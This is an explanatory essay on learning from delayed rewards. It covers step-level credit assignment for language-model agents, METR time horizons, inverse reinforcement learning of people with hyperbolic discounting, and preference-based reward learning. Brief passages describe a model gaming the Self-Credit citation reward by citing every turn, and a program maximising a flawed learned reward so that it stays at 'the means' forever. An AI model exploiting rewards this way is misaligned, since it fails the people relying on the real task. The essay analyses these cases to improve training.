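In most reinforcement learning, the discount function has to be chosen before learning, because each estimated value is already a discounted sum and changing the function means learning again. Researchers at Indiana University are developing programs that predict how much reward will arrive at each point on a timeline, in fine detail for the near future and more roughly further out. Such a program could choose a small reward that is close when the deadline is short, and switch to a larger reward further away when the deadline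 is longer, without relearning the task.

### One reward for a whole conversation

A language-model agent is a language model working in a loop. It writes an action, such as a web search or a command to run a program, then reads the result and writes the next action. Developers commonly train these agents with a single reward at the end of the task, often 1 for success and 0 for failure.

They could train a second network to estimate the value of each state along the way, but it would need to be about as large as the model itself, and training it can be unstable. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, does without one. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets the score

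(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Say the task is to buy a certain product from an online shop, and two attempts out of eight succeed. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success scores 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training then makes every action in a failed attempt less likely and every action in a successful one more likely, including opening any irrelevant pages along the way. If all eight attempts fail, each scores zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

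GRPO learns from whole outcomes, so it has the same noise problem as Monte Carlo learning. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks. It concludes that a single result at the end becomes less informative as the number of steps grows, and that researchers have mostly responded by creating signals for individual steps.

One way to create them is to use the hindsight ratio. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, show the model how a successful attempt ended, then calculate the probability the model now assigns to each action it took. Actions that are more probable than the attempt's average get extra credit on top of the GRPO score. The researchers call this method HCAPO and tested it with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, success rose from 66.1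 per cent with GRPO to 73.8 per cent. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, it rose from 77.6 to 91.4 per cent, and to 96.9 per cent when they also spread credit over neighbouring steps.

These gains are large for a rather crude version of the ratio. The ordinary probability of an action written in free text is hard to calculate, so the method uses the average over the attempt instead. As a result, an obvious action, such as opening the shop's search page, may get extra credit even though it is probable with or without hindsight.

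Zhu and colleagues merge the states shared by different attempts into a single map. Without querying the model again, they estimate the chance of success from each state by following where the attempts went next and how they ended. The reward for a step is the change in the logarithm of that chance. A step that doubles the chance from 20 to 40 per cent gets 0.69, and a later step that halves it gets −0.69. A good step therefore gets credit even in an attempt that eventually fails, which isn't possible with GRPO.

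This credit has the same form as potential-based shaping, with the logarithm of the chance as Φ. But the researchers then rescale the credits of actions taken from the same state, so the credits no longer cancel exactly, as they would in potential-based shaping. The method also needs attempts that pass through the same states, which is likely in a simulated kitchen but much less likely in an open-ended research project.

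Credit for single steps can be noisier than credit for the whole attempt, because fewer examples are available for each comparison. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes mixing the two in proportions that change from step to step. The step's own credit gets more weight when the model wrote something to which it had assigned a low probability, on the theory that it had a real choice at those steps. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, this method reached a success rate of 96.9 per cent, against 93.1 per cent for the best fixed mixture. Success fell to 88.5 per cent when the researchers randomly shuffled the weights among the steps of each attempt, which suggests that it matters which steps get which weights. However, all these figures come from the best point in a training run, and the main result is based on one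 trained model.

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) deals with tasks whose history is too long for the model to process at once. The model periodically replaces the history with a summary, and the researchers ask it to cite the earlier turns that contained important evidence. A cited turn in a successful attempt gets extra credit. The model could exploit this by citing every turn, so the researchers also compare attempts at the same question. If at least two successful attempts cite similar turns and no failed attempt does, those turns get even more credit. If both successful and failed attempts cite them, the extra credit is removed. Turns that only failed attempts cite get extra blame.

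On BrowseComp-Plus, where an agent answers difficult questions by searching a collection of documents, Self-Credit beat the strongest rival method by 8.5 percentage points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test had only 83 questions, so a lead of 8.5 points is about seven questions. Self-Credit also beat the strongest rival by 4.9 points on GAIA, a set of real-world research questions, so its lead is less likely to be luck.

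Splitting the final reward over steps seems to work, at least for small models on these tasks. But the tasks are short compared with the student's. In the tests of adaptive credit, ALFWorld allowed at most 50 steps and WebShop 15. A method that works at that length might not find the decisive step among the student's 1,095.

### Tasks that take people hours

Despite the results of these experiments, AI agents can complete some software tasks that take a person hours. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a range of tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which it is likely to succeed half the time. In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put this at around 110 minutes for leading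 models such as OpenAI's o3. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models were improving fast at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities were getting harder to measure. The update added tasks that METR estimated would take people far longer than the original ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

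The exact horizons are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that if METR's human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a model with a measured horizon of 110 minutes, that is a range of about 48 minutes to a little over four hours. The doubling time hardly changed in any version of the analysis. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) adds that going from 3 minutes of human time to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. But horizons have kept growing, and the claim that AI systems trained by reinforcement learning can't carry work through to a distant result is no longer tenable.

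However, a time horizon doesn't measure how well a system learns from late rewards. It doesn't measure delay either, since a model may finish in minutes what takes a person hours. Chen and colleagues also distinguish it from the number of steps a task needs, which is the horizon that matters for credit assignment.

A model can complete a long task without assigning any credit while it works, partly because it has read a huge amount of text in which people explain how to plan a program, what usually goes wrong and what to check first. It also gets feedback long before the end, because it can run the program and read the error message. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, together with improved reasoning and use of tools. Some of the ability comes from the software around the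 model. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes longer tasks when this software is better at storing notes, running tools and recovering from failures.

According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has also driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that other work may not have sped up as much. So training on a late reward can succeed when the model already solves some of the tasks and marking is quick and cheap.

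METR's newer tests include work that depends more on judgement, and the models did worse on it. When the models designed evaluations of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Delay may have little to do with this. People disagree about what makes a philosophical argument good, so a faster verdict wouldn't necessarily be a better training signal.

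The claim still holds for learning from the late signal itself. A program that learns only from final results needs a great many of them, and more as the number of decisions grows. Knowledge from text reduces how many results it needs, because the model succeeds more often from the start and has fewer pointless actions to rule out. Assigning credit to individual steps lets the model learn more from each result. Neither method helps with a question when nobody has written down the answer and the results have not come in.

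### Results that take years to arrive

A developer might get 8,000 results a day by training an agent on 1,000 software tasks, with eight attempts at each. A program that learned from exams like the student's would have to follow 8,000 students for three years to get as many, and one that learned from violinists would have to wait ten years.

The students' results would also be less useful. GRPO can compare eight attempts because they all start from the same place and differ only in what the model did and what happened next. The student can't go back to her first evening and repeat the course with more practice papers, so the program would have to compare her with other students. Those who do more practice papers may also have quieter homes or better teachers. The marshmallow studies had the same difficulty.

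An AI tutor could still give the student good advice today. Other people have already sat exams, and researchers have published experiments on which study methods work, including some that students wrongly think are useless. The tutor can learn this from text, without waiting for anyone's results.

But the tutor can't learn from text whether this student will be glad, at forty, that she became a doctor. Only her own outcome will show that, and it will come too late to change how she spends tonight. Until then, the tutor has to go by what she says and does, and what she does in May may not match what she said in September.

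## Inferring goals from people whose choices change with time

In September the student said she wanted to pass, and in May she keeps going out. An AI tutor has to use this mixed evidence to work out what she wants. The usual method for inferring people's goals from their behaviour is *inverse reinforcement learning*. It starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning.

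Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give a machine a reward function to pursue. A machine could copy what people do instead, but a tutor that copied a student who goes out when they should be studying would plan more evenings out. A reward function is also often a much shorter description than a full account of the behaviour, and it still applies when circumstances change.

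To get from behaviour to rewards, an observer needs a *behavioural model*, which is an assumption about how a person turns her goals into actions. The most common one is *Boltzmann rationality*. It assumes that people plan well but make random mistakes, and that they make more of them when two options are nearly as good as each other:

probability of an action ∝ e^(b × value of the action)

Here the value of an action is the return the person can expect after taking it, and b measures how reliably she picks the better option. When b is 1, she picks the better option about 73 per cent of the time if it is better by 1, and more than 99 per cent of the time if it is better by 5. The observer works backwards from her choices to the values. If the student studies on 73 per cent of evenings, studying must be better by 1. Economists use the same model under the name *dynamic discrete choice*, as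 *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out, so their results apply here.

Random mistakes should go in all directions, but temptation pulls a student towards going out every time. *Learning (meta-)preferences*, an essay on how an AI might deduce what people want, lists procrastination among the failings that "true preferences plus noise" doesn't easily describe.

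### One refusal, two explanations

Suppose someone refuses to pay $10 now for a benefit that will arrive in ten days. She may value the benefit at $15 but discount it hyperbolically, with a discount rate k of 0.1 per day. It is then worth only 15/(1 + 0.1 × 10), or $7.50, to her now. Or she may value the benefit at $9 and not discount it. She refuses in both cases, but only the first might lead her to wish later that she had accepted.

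We can tell the two explanations apart by offering her the same benefit in two days. Under the first, she now values it at 15/1.2, or 12.5, and accepts. Under the second, she still values it at 9 and refuses. One extra offer is enough only because we allowed just two explanations. If she accepts, she might instead value the benefit at 20 and have a k of 0.2, and we would need more offers to find out.

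Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) prove in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that if an observer knows only what people chose and what their choices led to, any discount factors can fit the choices perfectly, given the right rewards. The proof works backwards from the last period. Because no future rewards affect choices in that period, the observer can infer the rewards directly, measured against one option whose reward is set to zero. For the period before, the observer picks any discount factors, calculates what the future is worth, and treats the rest of the value implied by the choices as immediate reward.

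Suppose a student's choices show that studying beats going out by 2 overall, and that studying makes the last period better by 10. If she gives the future half weight, studying must be worse than going out by 3 at the time, because −3 + 0.5 × 10 is 2. If she gives it a weight of 0.9, studying must be worse by 7. An impatient student who mildly dislikes studying would therefore behave the same way as a patient one who hates it.

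### The gym membership

The problem gets harder when a person's preferences change over time. In an example from Skalse and Abate, someone can buy a gym membership, for a reward of −1, or go home. If she buys it, she can exercise, for a reward of −16, or go home. If she exercises, she then enjoys the benefits, for a reward of 30. Going home is always worth 0. She discounts hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t).

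| | Buy | Exercise | Enjoy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before buying | −1 | −16/2 = −8 | 30/3 = 10 | +1 |
| After buying | (already paid) | −16 | 30/2 = 15 | −1 |

Before she buys the membership, the whole plan is worth +1 to her. Once she has bought it, exercising is worth −1 and she would rather go home.

Her next choice depends on how she deals with her own changes of mind. A *resolute* planner makes a plan at the start and keeps to it, so she buys the membership and exercises. A *naive* planner makes a new plan at every step and always expects to follow it, so she buys the membership and then goes home. A *sophisticated* planner foresees that she would go home and lose 1 on the membership, so she never buys it. All three would do the same thing if they discounted exponentially.

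Suppose an observer knows what buying and exercising cost her, but not how much she would enjoy the benefits. He assumes that she is consistent and doesn't discount. If she is a resolute planner, he correctly concludes that the benefits are worth more than 17, the total cost. If she is a sophisticated planner, he wrongly concludes that they are worth less than 17 and that she doesn't care much about being fit, when they would be worth 30 to her.

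No value for the benefits can explain the naive planner's choices. If they were worth more than 16, she would have exercised, and if they were worth less than 17, she would not have bought the membership. The observer could treat the purchase as a random mistake, but not if she makes it every January. He would then have to conclude that she likes buying gym memberships, and an AI assistant that inferred this would keep renewing hers.

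Resolute planners can also confuse an observer who arrives late. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, a person can have a reward of 2 now or 3 one step later. If she decides on the spot, the 3 is worth only 1.5 to her, so she takes the 2. If she planned two steps earlier, the 2 was worth 0.67 and the 3 was worth 0.75, so she waits. Two people with the same rewards and discount function can therefore act differently in the same situation if one of them decided earlier.

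Skalse and Abate leave open which kind of planner people most resemble. Many people are probably somewhere between naive and sophisticated, like the students who set themselves early deadlines but not early enough. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2021) represents this with an extra number that the observer must estimate, the β a person expects to have in future. Someone whose β is 0.75 might expect it to be 0.9, and so plan for too little temptation.

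### Inferring the bias along with the preference

If an observer doesn't know how someone plans, he can try to infer that too. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that considers a large number of possible people. Each has her own rewards, beliefs about the world, discount rate and tendency to act at random, and each is consistent, naive or sophisticated. The program calculates how likely each of them would be to do what the observed person did, then applies Bayes' rule:

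P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person)

They tested it on people choosing lunch in an imaginary town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Each meal gives one reward immediately and another a step later, so a donut can be tempting when the shop is near even if the café is better overall.

In one case, a woman taking the shortest route to the café passes a donut shop and goes in. If she had only wanted a donut, she would have gone to a nearer branch. The program infers that she either acts very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, the café must be worth more to her than a donut, or she wouldn't have set off for it, but not much more, or she wouldn't have given in. In a second case, a woman reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the donut shop. She may have been avoiding temptation, or she may have been heading for the noodle shop without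 knowing that it was closed. The program gives each explanation a probability.

In the most interesting case, a person eats donuts at two of three lunches and takes the longer route to the café for the other. A method that assumes her choices are consistent infers that she prefers donuts, but the program put the probability that she prefers the café at 59 per cent. When Evans and colleagues showed the same lunches to 50 people, 54 per cent said she preferred the café. The researchers count this as agreement, but the margin of error was 7 points, so the group may have been evenly divided.

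Their other experiments are better evidence that people explain choices this way. They told 120 participants that the person choosing lunch knew the town, and showed them two earlier lunches that suggested she preferred the café. These participants rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. Another 71 participants saw only one lunch and didn't know what she knew. They more often suggested that she had a false belief or simply liked one branch better. The program ranked the same three explanations as most likely as the participants did. Because the people in the town were invented, these experiments test only whether the program's judgements match ours, not whether ours are right.

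*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, November 2026) applied a related idea to real behaviour. The researchers recorded 52 people crossing a simulated road and used existing recordings of 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. The standard method assumes that people look ahead indefinitely. Their program instead learned one reward function together with several planners that look different distances ahead, and a rule that sets each planner's weight in each situation. On attempts not used to train it, the program correctly predicted the person's next action 64.7 per cent of the time on the road and 71.8 per cent on the highway, compared with 54.9 and 62.9 per cent for the standard method.

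This clearly improves prediction, but it doesn't show that the rewards are right. Kim and colleagues note that different pairs of rewards and planners can produce the same behaviour. Their highway planners also planned at most 4.8 seconds ahead, while the student's exam is three years away.

### What unlimited observation leaves open

Researchers have known since Ng and Russell's first paper on inverse reinforcement learning that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recounts. Skalse and Abate asked how severe this ambiguity is when discounting isn't exponential. They imagined an ideal observer who knows a person's discount function, how she plans and how often she makes random mistakes, and who has watched her long enough to know the exact probability of everything she might do.

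Even this observer can learn only how much better one action is than another in the same situation, not how good the situation itself is. Skalse and Abate prove that, for naive and sophisticated planners, the remaining ambiguity is a version of potential-based shaping, the extra reward that cancels out over a whole episode. This ambiguity is harmless if the observer only wants to know what she would do under her own discount function, but it can mislead him if he wants to know what would be best for her under a different one, such as a more patient assistant's.

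We can see this at the gym by comparing two naive people who both weight a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t).

| Reward for | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a membership | −1 | +1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 0 |

The first person is the one from the original example. The second likes buying memberships and gets nothing out of exercise. For both, buying looks better than going home by 1, and exercising afterwards looks worse than going home by 1. With b at 1, both buy a membership 73 per cent of the time and use it 27 per cent of the time. An observer at this gym could not tell them apart, however long they watched. But without discounting, the first person would be best off exercising, for a total of 13, and the second would be best off buying a membership and going home.

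Skalse and Abate prove that for any reward function, there is another that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting, unless the exponential matches the person's own discounting over the first step. This holds in almost any episodic environment, where every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, because it requires only that the person's actions affect where she ends up. If the two match over the first step but differ at some later delay, the same problem still arises in at least some environments.

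These theorems are often relevant even when nobody discounts hyperbolically. For example, they cover a person with a discount factor (γ) of 0.9 whose assistant uses 0.99. The problem comes from changing the discount function, and people's inconsistency matters mainly because it gives an assistant a reason to change it.

The theorems prove that a misleading reward function exists, but not that a sensible method would choose it. An observer could start out doubting that someone buys gym memberships for fun, as most of us would. The proofs also require episodes that end, because the hyperbolic weights 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … add up to infinity over an endless episode. They assume that each person is purely resolute, naive or sophisticated apart from random mistakes, is not averse to risk, and has willpower that doesn't fluctuate. Skalse and Abate also leave for later the case where the observer is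 wrong about the person's discount function, which is the most likely case in practice.

### Changing the delays

Each theorem concerns a person in one environment, so an obvious reply is to watch her in several. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that an observer can recover someone's rewards, up to a constant, by watching her in two environments that differ enough, or under two different discount factors. The proof assumes Boltzmann-style choices and exponential discounting. A tutor can't ask the student to adopt a different discount factor, but could vary her environment by changing how soon things happen.

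If the benefits of exercise came immediately, the first person at the gym would gain 14 by exercising and would nearly always do it. The second would still lose 1. But a gym can't make people fit on the first day, and paying them to come would add a separate reward.

Economists look for events that change later payoffs without changing present ones. Suppose medical schools announce that they will take more students. For a student preparing for an exam she needs for admission, passing is now worth more, but studying is no more or less pleasant than before. If she starts studying more, she must be giving the future some weight, and the size of the change suggests how much. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that one such event narrows her possible discount factors to a finite number, but sometimes more than one.

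Adding present bias makes this harder. In theory, Abbring and colleagues could usually determine both β and δ with at least two such events. In simulated data, they could estimate β × δ well, but not β or δ alone, because both parameters affected choices in nearly the same way. The difference matters for the student because a low β would make her break her own plans, while a low δ would not.

It is easier to find a person's discount function if we already know her rewards. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, do this by looking at the moments when someone switches from one action to another. At that moment both actions must be worth the same to her, which gives the observer an equation to solve. Take the person who planned to wait for $110 but switched to $100 five days before the first payment. From

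100 / (1 + 5k) = 110 / (1 + 6k)

we get k = 0.2.

Their method also handles harder cases, in which a person acts continuously and her surroundings change at random. In one simulation she decides whether to save or spend as interest rates change, and in another she moves along a line between a small reward nearby and a larger one further away. Even after the researchers added random noise to the switching times, the method recovered a close approximation of the discount function they had used. They haven't yet tested it on people.

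The estimate of k is accurate only if the assumed rewards are. If the extra $10 is worth only $5 to her, the same switch gives a k of 0.067, a third of the first estimate.

### Watching what people commit to

Abbring and colleagues suggest that commitments may be more informative than ordinary choices. Suppose the gym offers a contract that fines members 2 if they don't exercise. After joining, going home is worth −2 and exercising −1, so even someone tempted to go home will exercise. The sophisticated planner, who would never have bought an ordinary membership, signs the contract because the plan is worth +1 to her. A person who doesn't care about being fit has no reason to sign, so an observer who had mistaken the sophisticated planner for such a person can correct the error.

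Offering a commitment contract doesn't identify everyone whose preferences change with time. A naive planner expects to exercise anyway, so she wouldn't pay extra for a contract that fines her for skipping, and neither would a resolute planner, who keeps to her plan without one. According to *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019), looking for students who set their own deadlines is a conservative way to find people who know that they are inconsistent, because it misses some of them. People can also sign a contract without knowing that they are inconsistent, as in the fitness-centre experiment.

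The same paper warns against relying only on when people get things done. A student who hands in an essay on the last day may have put it off because of present bias, or she may have been waiting for an evening when writing it would be less of a nuisance. The paper shows that estimates of her patience based on the same behaviour can differ greatly under different common assumptions about how that nuisance varies from day to day.

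### When a bias helps the observer

Inconsistency has so far only made the observer's job harder, but perfectly consistent people can also be uninformative. Someone who never discounts will go to the gym whether the benefits are worth 18 or 18,000, so an observer who sees her there learns only that they are worth more than 17.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested how much an observer can learn about the rewards of people with different biases. They used simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's true rewards well enough to check the observer's conclusions. In one test, a driver had one of four possible reward functions, which differed in how much she cared about speed. If she planned seven steps ahead, she merged between two other cars whichever reward function she had, so the observer learned almost nothing. If she planned only three steps ahead and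 cared enough about speed, she drove off the road to overtake. From this, the observer learned about as much as it would from ruling out two of the four reward functions.

Researchers tested various biases in small random environments, including hyperbolic discounting, excessive optimism and an illusion of control. With enough data, every bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses made people's choices more informative about their goals than a perfect planner's choices, at least at some strength of the bias.

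These gains depend on knowing the bias. An observer who assumed that a biased person was only making random mistakes sometimes did worse than if he had ignored her behaviour and kept his initial guess. Any one person's discount rate is uncertain, so it helps that the observer often didn't need to know the exact strength of the bias. Knowing its type was frequently enough to do much better than assuming random mistakes, and an observer who knew that someone was short-sighted did better even with the wrong formula for it.

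*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies one-off choices between two options. It reports that the less certain the right choice is, the more easily an observer can learn which kind of mistake a person would rather avoid. A doctor who treats an obviously ill patient reveals little about her priorities, but one who treats a borderline case shows that she would rather treat someone needlessly than miss an illness.

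People may also choose badly because they are still learning. The student might study one topic at a time in her first year before she finds out that mixing them works better. An observer who assumed that she already knew how to study would infer that she liked sticking to one topic. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer from watching someone improve with experience. They prove that some methods can recover the learner's rewards under certain assumptions about how she learns, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

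### Telling goals from mistakes

All these methods assume something about how people plan. Without such an assumption, an observer would have to infer both a reward function and a *planner*, the rule that turns rewards into behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

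Suppose a woman buys a gym membership and goes home without using it. She may want to be fit but plan naively. She may plan perfectly and want an unused membership. She may want nothing and be following a fixed routine. Or she may want to be unfit and plan backwards, always choosing what is worst for her goals. This last explanation reverses both the rewards and the planner of the first, so the reversals cancel out and the behaviour stays the same.

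Watching people in more environments could distinguish the two gym members with different rewards, but it can't settle this for her, because an observer can always say that she wanted to do whatever she did.

Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do, would probably not identify a person's real goals. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. "She wants whatever she does" needs only a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it must also specify which actions were mistakes and how bad they were. For example, it would have to include why an irrelevant number has more influence on what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. The backwards explanation is about as long as the realistic one, because reversing two signs takes almost no code.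 An observer who favoured short explanations would therefore tend to reject the realistic one, and couldn't use length to tell it from the backwards one.

The proofs hold for any programming language in which a few basic operations are short to write. The claim that realistic explanations are longer is a conjecture, based on how detailed human biases are and how much people disagree about what is rational. It seems likely to be true, but even without it, simplicity can't rule out the backwards explanation.

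We still judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake. The program that inferred preferences from people's lunch choices had one built in. It counted the café as the true preference if the café's rewards were larger before discounting, which made eating the donut a lapse. Someone who thinks we find out what we really want only when the donut is in front of us could write a different program that fits the same choices equally well.

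An observer may need only a few of these assumptions. If he assumes that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, he can reject the backwards explanation. If he also assumes that nobody wants an unused gym membership for its own sake, he can reject another. His conclusions still depend on assumptions that somebody has to choose, as do the judgements we make about our friends.

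### Asking people what they meant

The student could also tell the tutor what she wants. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A method that relied only on his behaviour might predict every cigarette correctly and still fail to infer that he wants to quit, though he would say so if asked.

What people say is also behaviour, so to interpret it the tutor has to assume that the student is honest and knows her own mind. This is usually reasonable, but Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that people's accounts of their values can change with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. Her answers can also change over time. In September she may say that she wants to pass, and in May that she would rather see her friends, and mean it both times. Which wish an assistant should serve is then a moral question as well as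 a factual one.

Evidence about what a person wants is more convincing when several kinds agree. For example, we could treat a choice as a mistake if the person tried to prevent it beforehand and regretted it afterwards. Suppose a student gives her games console to a friend in September to help her study, goes out in May, and regrets it the next morning. By this rule, her evening out was a mistake, but skipping the gym is not a mistake for someone who is delighted with her evening. The rule is sensible, but it can fail. Another student might give away her console and feel guilty about every evening out because her parents want her to be a doctor, even though she doesn't want to pass her exams at all.

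## When a learned reward mistakes the effort for the goal

A student may find it hard to say what she wants in general, but easy to say which of two evenings went better. Developers rely on such comparisons in *preference-based reward learning*. They show people pairs of short recordings of behaviour, called *segments*, ask which one in each pair is better, and fit a reward function to the answers. They then train a program to maximise the fitted reward. Developers have trained many language models this way, with people comparing two replies to the same message.

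The method has a weakness when rewards are delayed. People judge a segment partly by what they expect to happen next, so a dull evening of studying for an exam can look better to them than a pleasant evening out. If the method doesn't account for this, the fitted reward for studying will include some of the value of passing the exam.

### Fitting a reward to choices

The standard method, which Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, assumes that people add up the rewards within each segment and tend to choose the larger sum. If the two sums are A and B, the chance that someone chooses the first segment is

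1 / (1 + e^−(A − B))

This is the *logistic* formula, which applies Boltzmann rationality to segments instead of single actions. If the sums are equal, the chance is one half. If A's sum is larger by 2, the chance is 88 per cent.

To fit the rewards, a program starts with arbitrary numbers and adjusts them to make the answers people gave as probable as it can. Suppose the student often compares an evening of study with an evening out, and chooses the study 88 per cent of the time. The fitted reward for the evening of study will be 2 higher than for the evening out. But she may have chosen to study because it brings her closer to passing, even though she would have enjoyed the evening out more.

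### People look ahead

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that when people compare two segments of behaviour, they consider where each one starts and ends as well as its sum of rewards. In their example, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another has just escaped a crash with only a scrape. The speeding car's segment has the larger sum of rewards because the car has lost nothing so far, but most people would prefer the other segment.

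They tested the idea on 50 people, who first learned a game about a delivery van. Most moves cost a dollar or two, reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep lost $50. The players then compared pairs of short drives, giving 1,812 answers. Among pairs with the same difference in rewards, people tended to prefer the drive that had improved the van's prospects more. A formula that counted these prospects gave people's answers an average probability of about 57 per cent (a geometric average), compared with 54 per cent for the sum of rewards alone and 50 per cent for guessing. The gain is modest and neither formula predicts single answers well, but the prospects clearly influenced people's answers.

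People's expectations about the program can also affect their answers. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare fast and cautious driving by a simulated self-driving car. Some had first watched a video of the car driving well, and others had watched it drift across lanes and crash. Those who had seen it crash preferred the cautious driving more often (p = 0.015), although every segment they compared showed legal driving. The effect was small, and neither group differed clearly from people who had seen no video. The analysis covered 138 people and included only the answers they felt extremely sure of.

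A mistaken expectation can do a lot of harm when a task is long. Dandekar and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting, a mistake of δ about what one action is worth can lower the trained program's return by as much as δ / (1 − γ), which is the mistake multiplied by the effective horizon. The typical loss may be much smaller.

### How the worth of the end gets into the means

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, who used the example of Alice's vegetables, worked out what the standard method learns from people who look ahead. Suppose that someone compares two single steps from the same state s, one leading to state x and the other to state y. If she looks ahead, the steps are worth

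r(s) + V(x) and r(s) + V(y)

to her, where r is her true reward and V is the value she expects from each state onward. Her choice depends only on V(x) − V(y), because r(s) is the same for both. The standard method assumes that she is comparing

r̂(s) + r̂(x) and r̂(s) + r̂(y)

where r̂ is the reward function that the program is fitting. The only way to match her choices is to make r̂(x) − r̂(y) equal to V(x) − V(y). If the comparisons connect all the states, directly or through others, this holds for every pair, so

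r̂ = V + a constant

The developer has therefore recovered her value function and mistaken it for her reward function. The student's state a month before the exam gets a high fitted reward, even though the studying is unpleasant. Collecting more answers doesn't help, since the result already assumes an unlimited number of them. With longer segments, Marklund and colleagues expect the fitted function to be a mixture of reward and value.

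Developers often reward useful steps on purpose to speed up learning. Potential-based shaping subtracts the extra reward when the program leaves a state, but a learned reward that mistakes the effort for the goal has no such correction, so rewarding the steps may not be harmless.

### Three states

Marklund and colleagues show how badly this can go with an example that has only three states, which we can call waiting, the means and the end. Their rewards are 0, −1 and 20. Each time a program tries to leave waiting, it has a 0.01 chance of reaching the means. From there it can go on to the end or stay put. After the end it always returns to waiting.

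A program that does the whole task takes 102 steps on average: 100 waiting, one at the means and one at the end. It earns 19 in that time, or about 0.19 per step, which is the highest rate possible. If the proxy reward at the means is 1 instead of −1 and everything else is right, the whole task appears to earn 21, or about 0.21 per step. But staying at the means appears to earn 1 per step, so a program that maximises the proxy goes there and never leaves. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

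The last column of the table gives the rewards that the standard method would fit to one-step comparisons, with waiting set to 0.

| | True reward | Slightly wrong proxy | Fitted to one-step comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 1 | 18.6 |
| End | 20 | 20 | 19.8 |
| Average for the whole task | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Average for staying at the means | −1 | 1 | 18.6 |

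The fitted reward makes the means look almost as good as the end, because someone who has reached the means is only one step away from the end. A much smaller error would still trap the program at the means. If we mix the true reward with the value function, the program gets stuck there once value makes up just over 6 per cent of the mixture. If the developer uses the fully fitted reward, making the end more attractive hardly helps. With the same 0.01 chance of leaving the waiting state, the program stays at the means whenever the end is worth more than about 1.01. The task is only worth doing if the end is worth more than 1, so the program fails on almost every version of the task worth doing.

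The example is so sensitive because the program can't often visit the high-reward end but can stay at the means as long as it likes. The means has a high value, although its true reward is well below average. Without the long wait, the slightly wrong proxy would do no harm. If the program could always leave the waiting state at once, the whole task would take three steps and appear to earn 7 per step, far more than the 1 per step from staying at the means.

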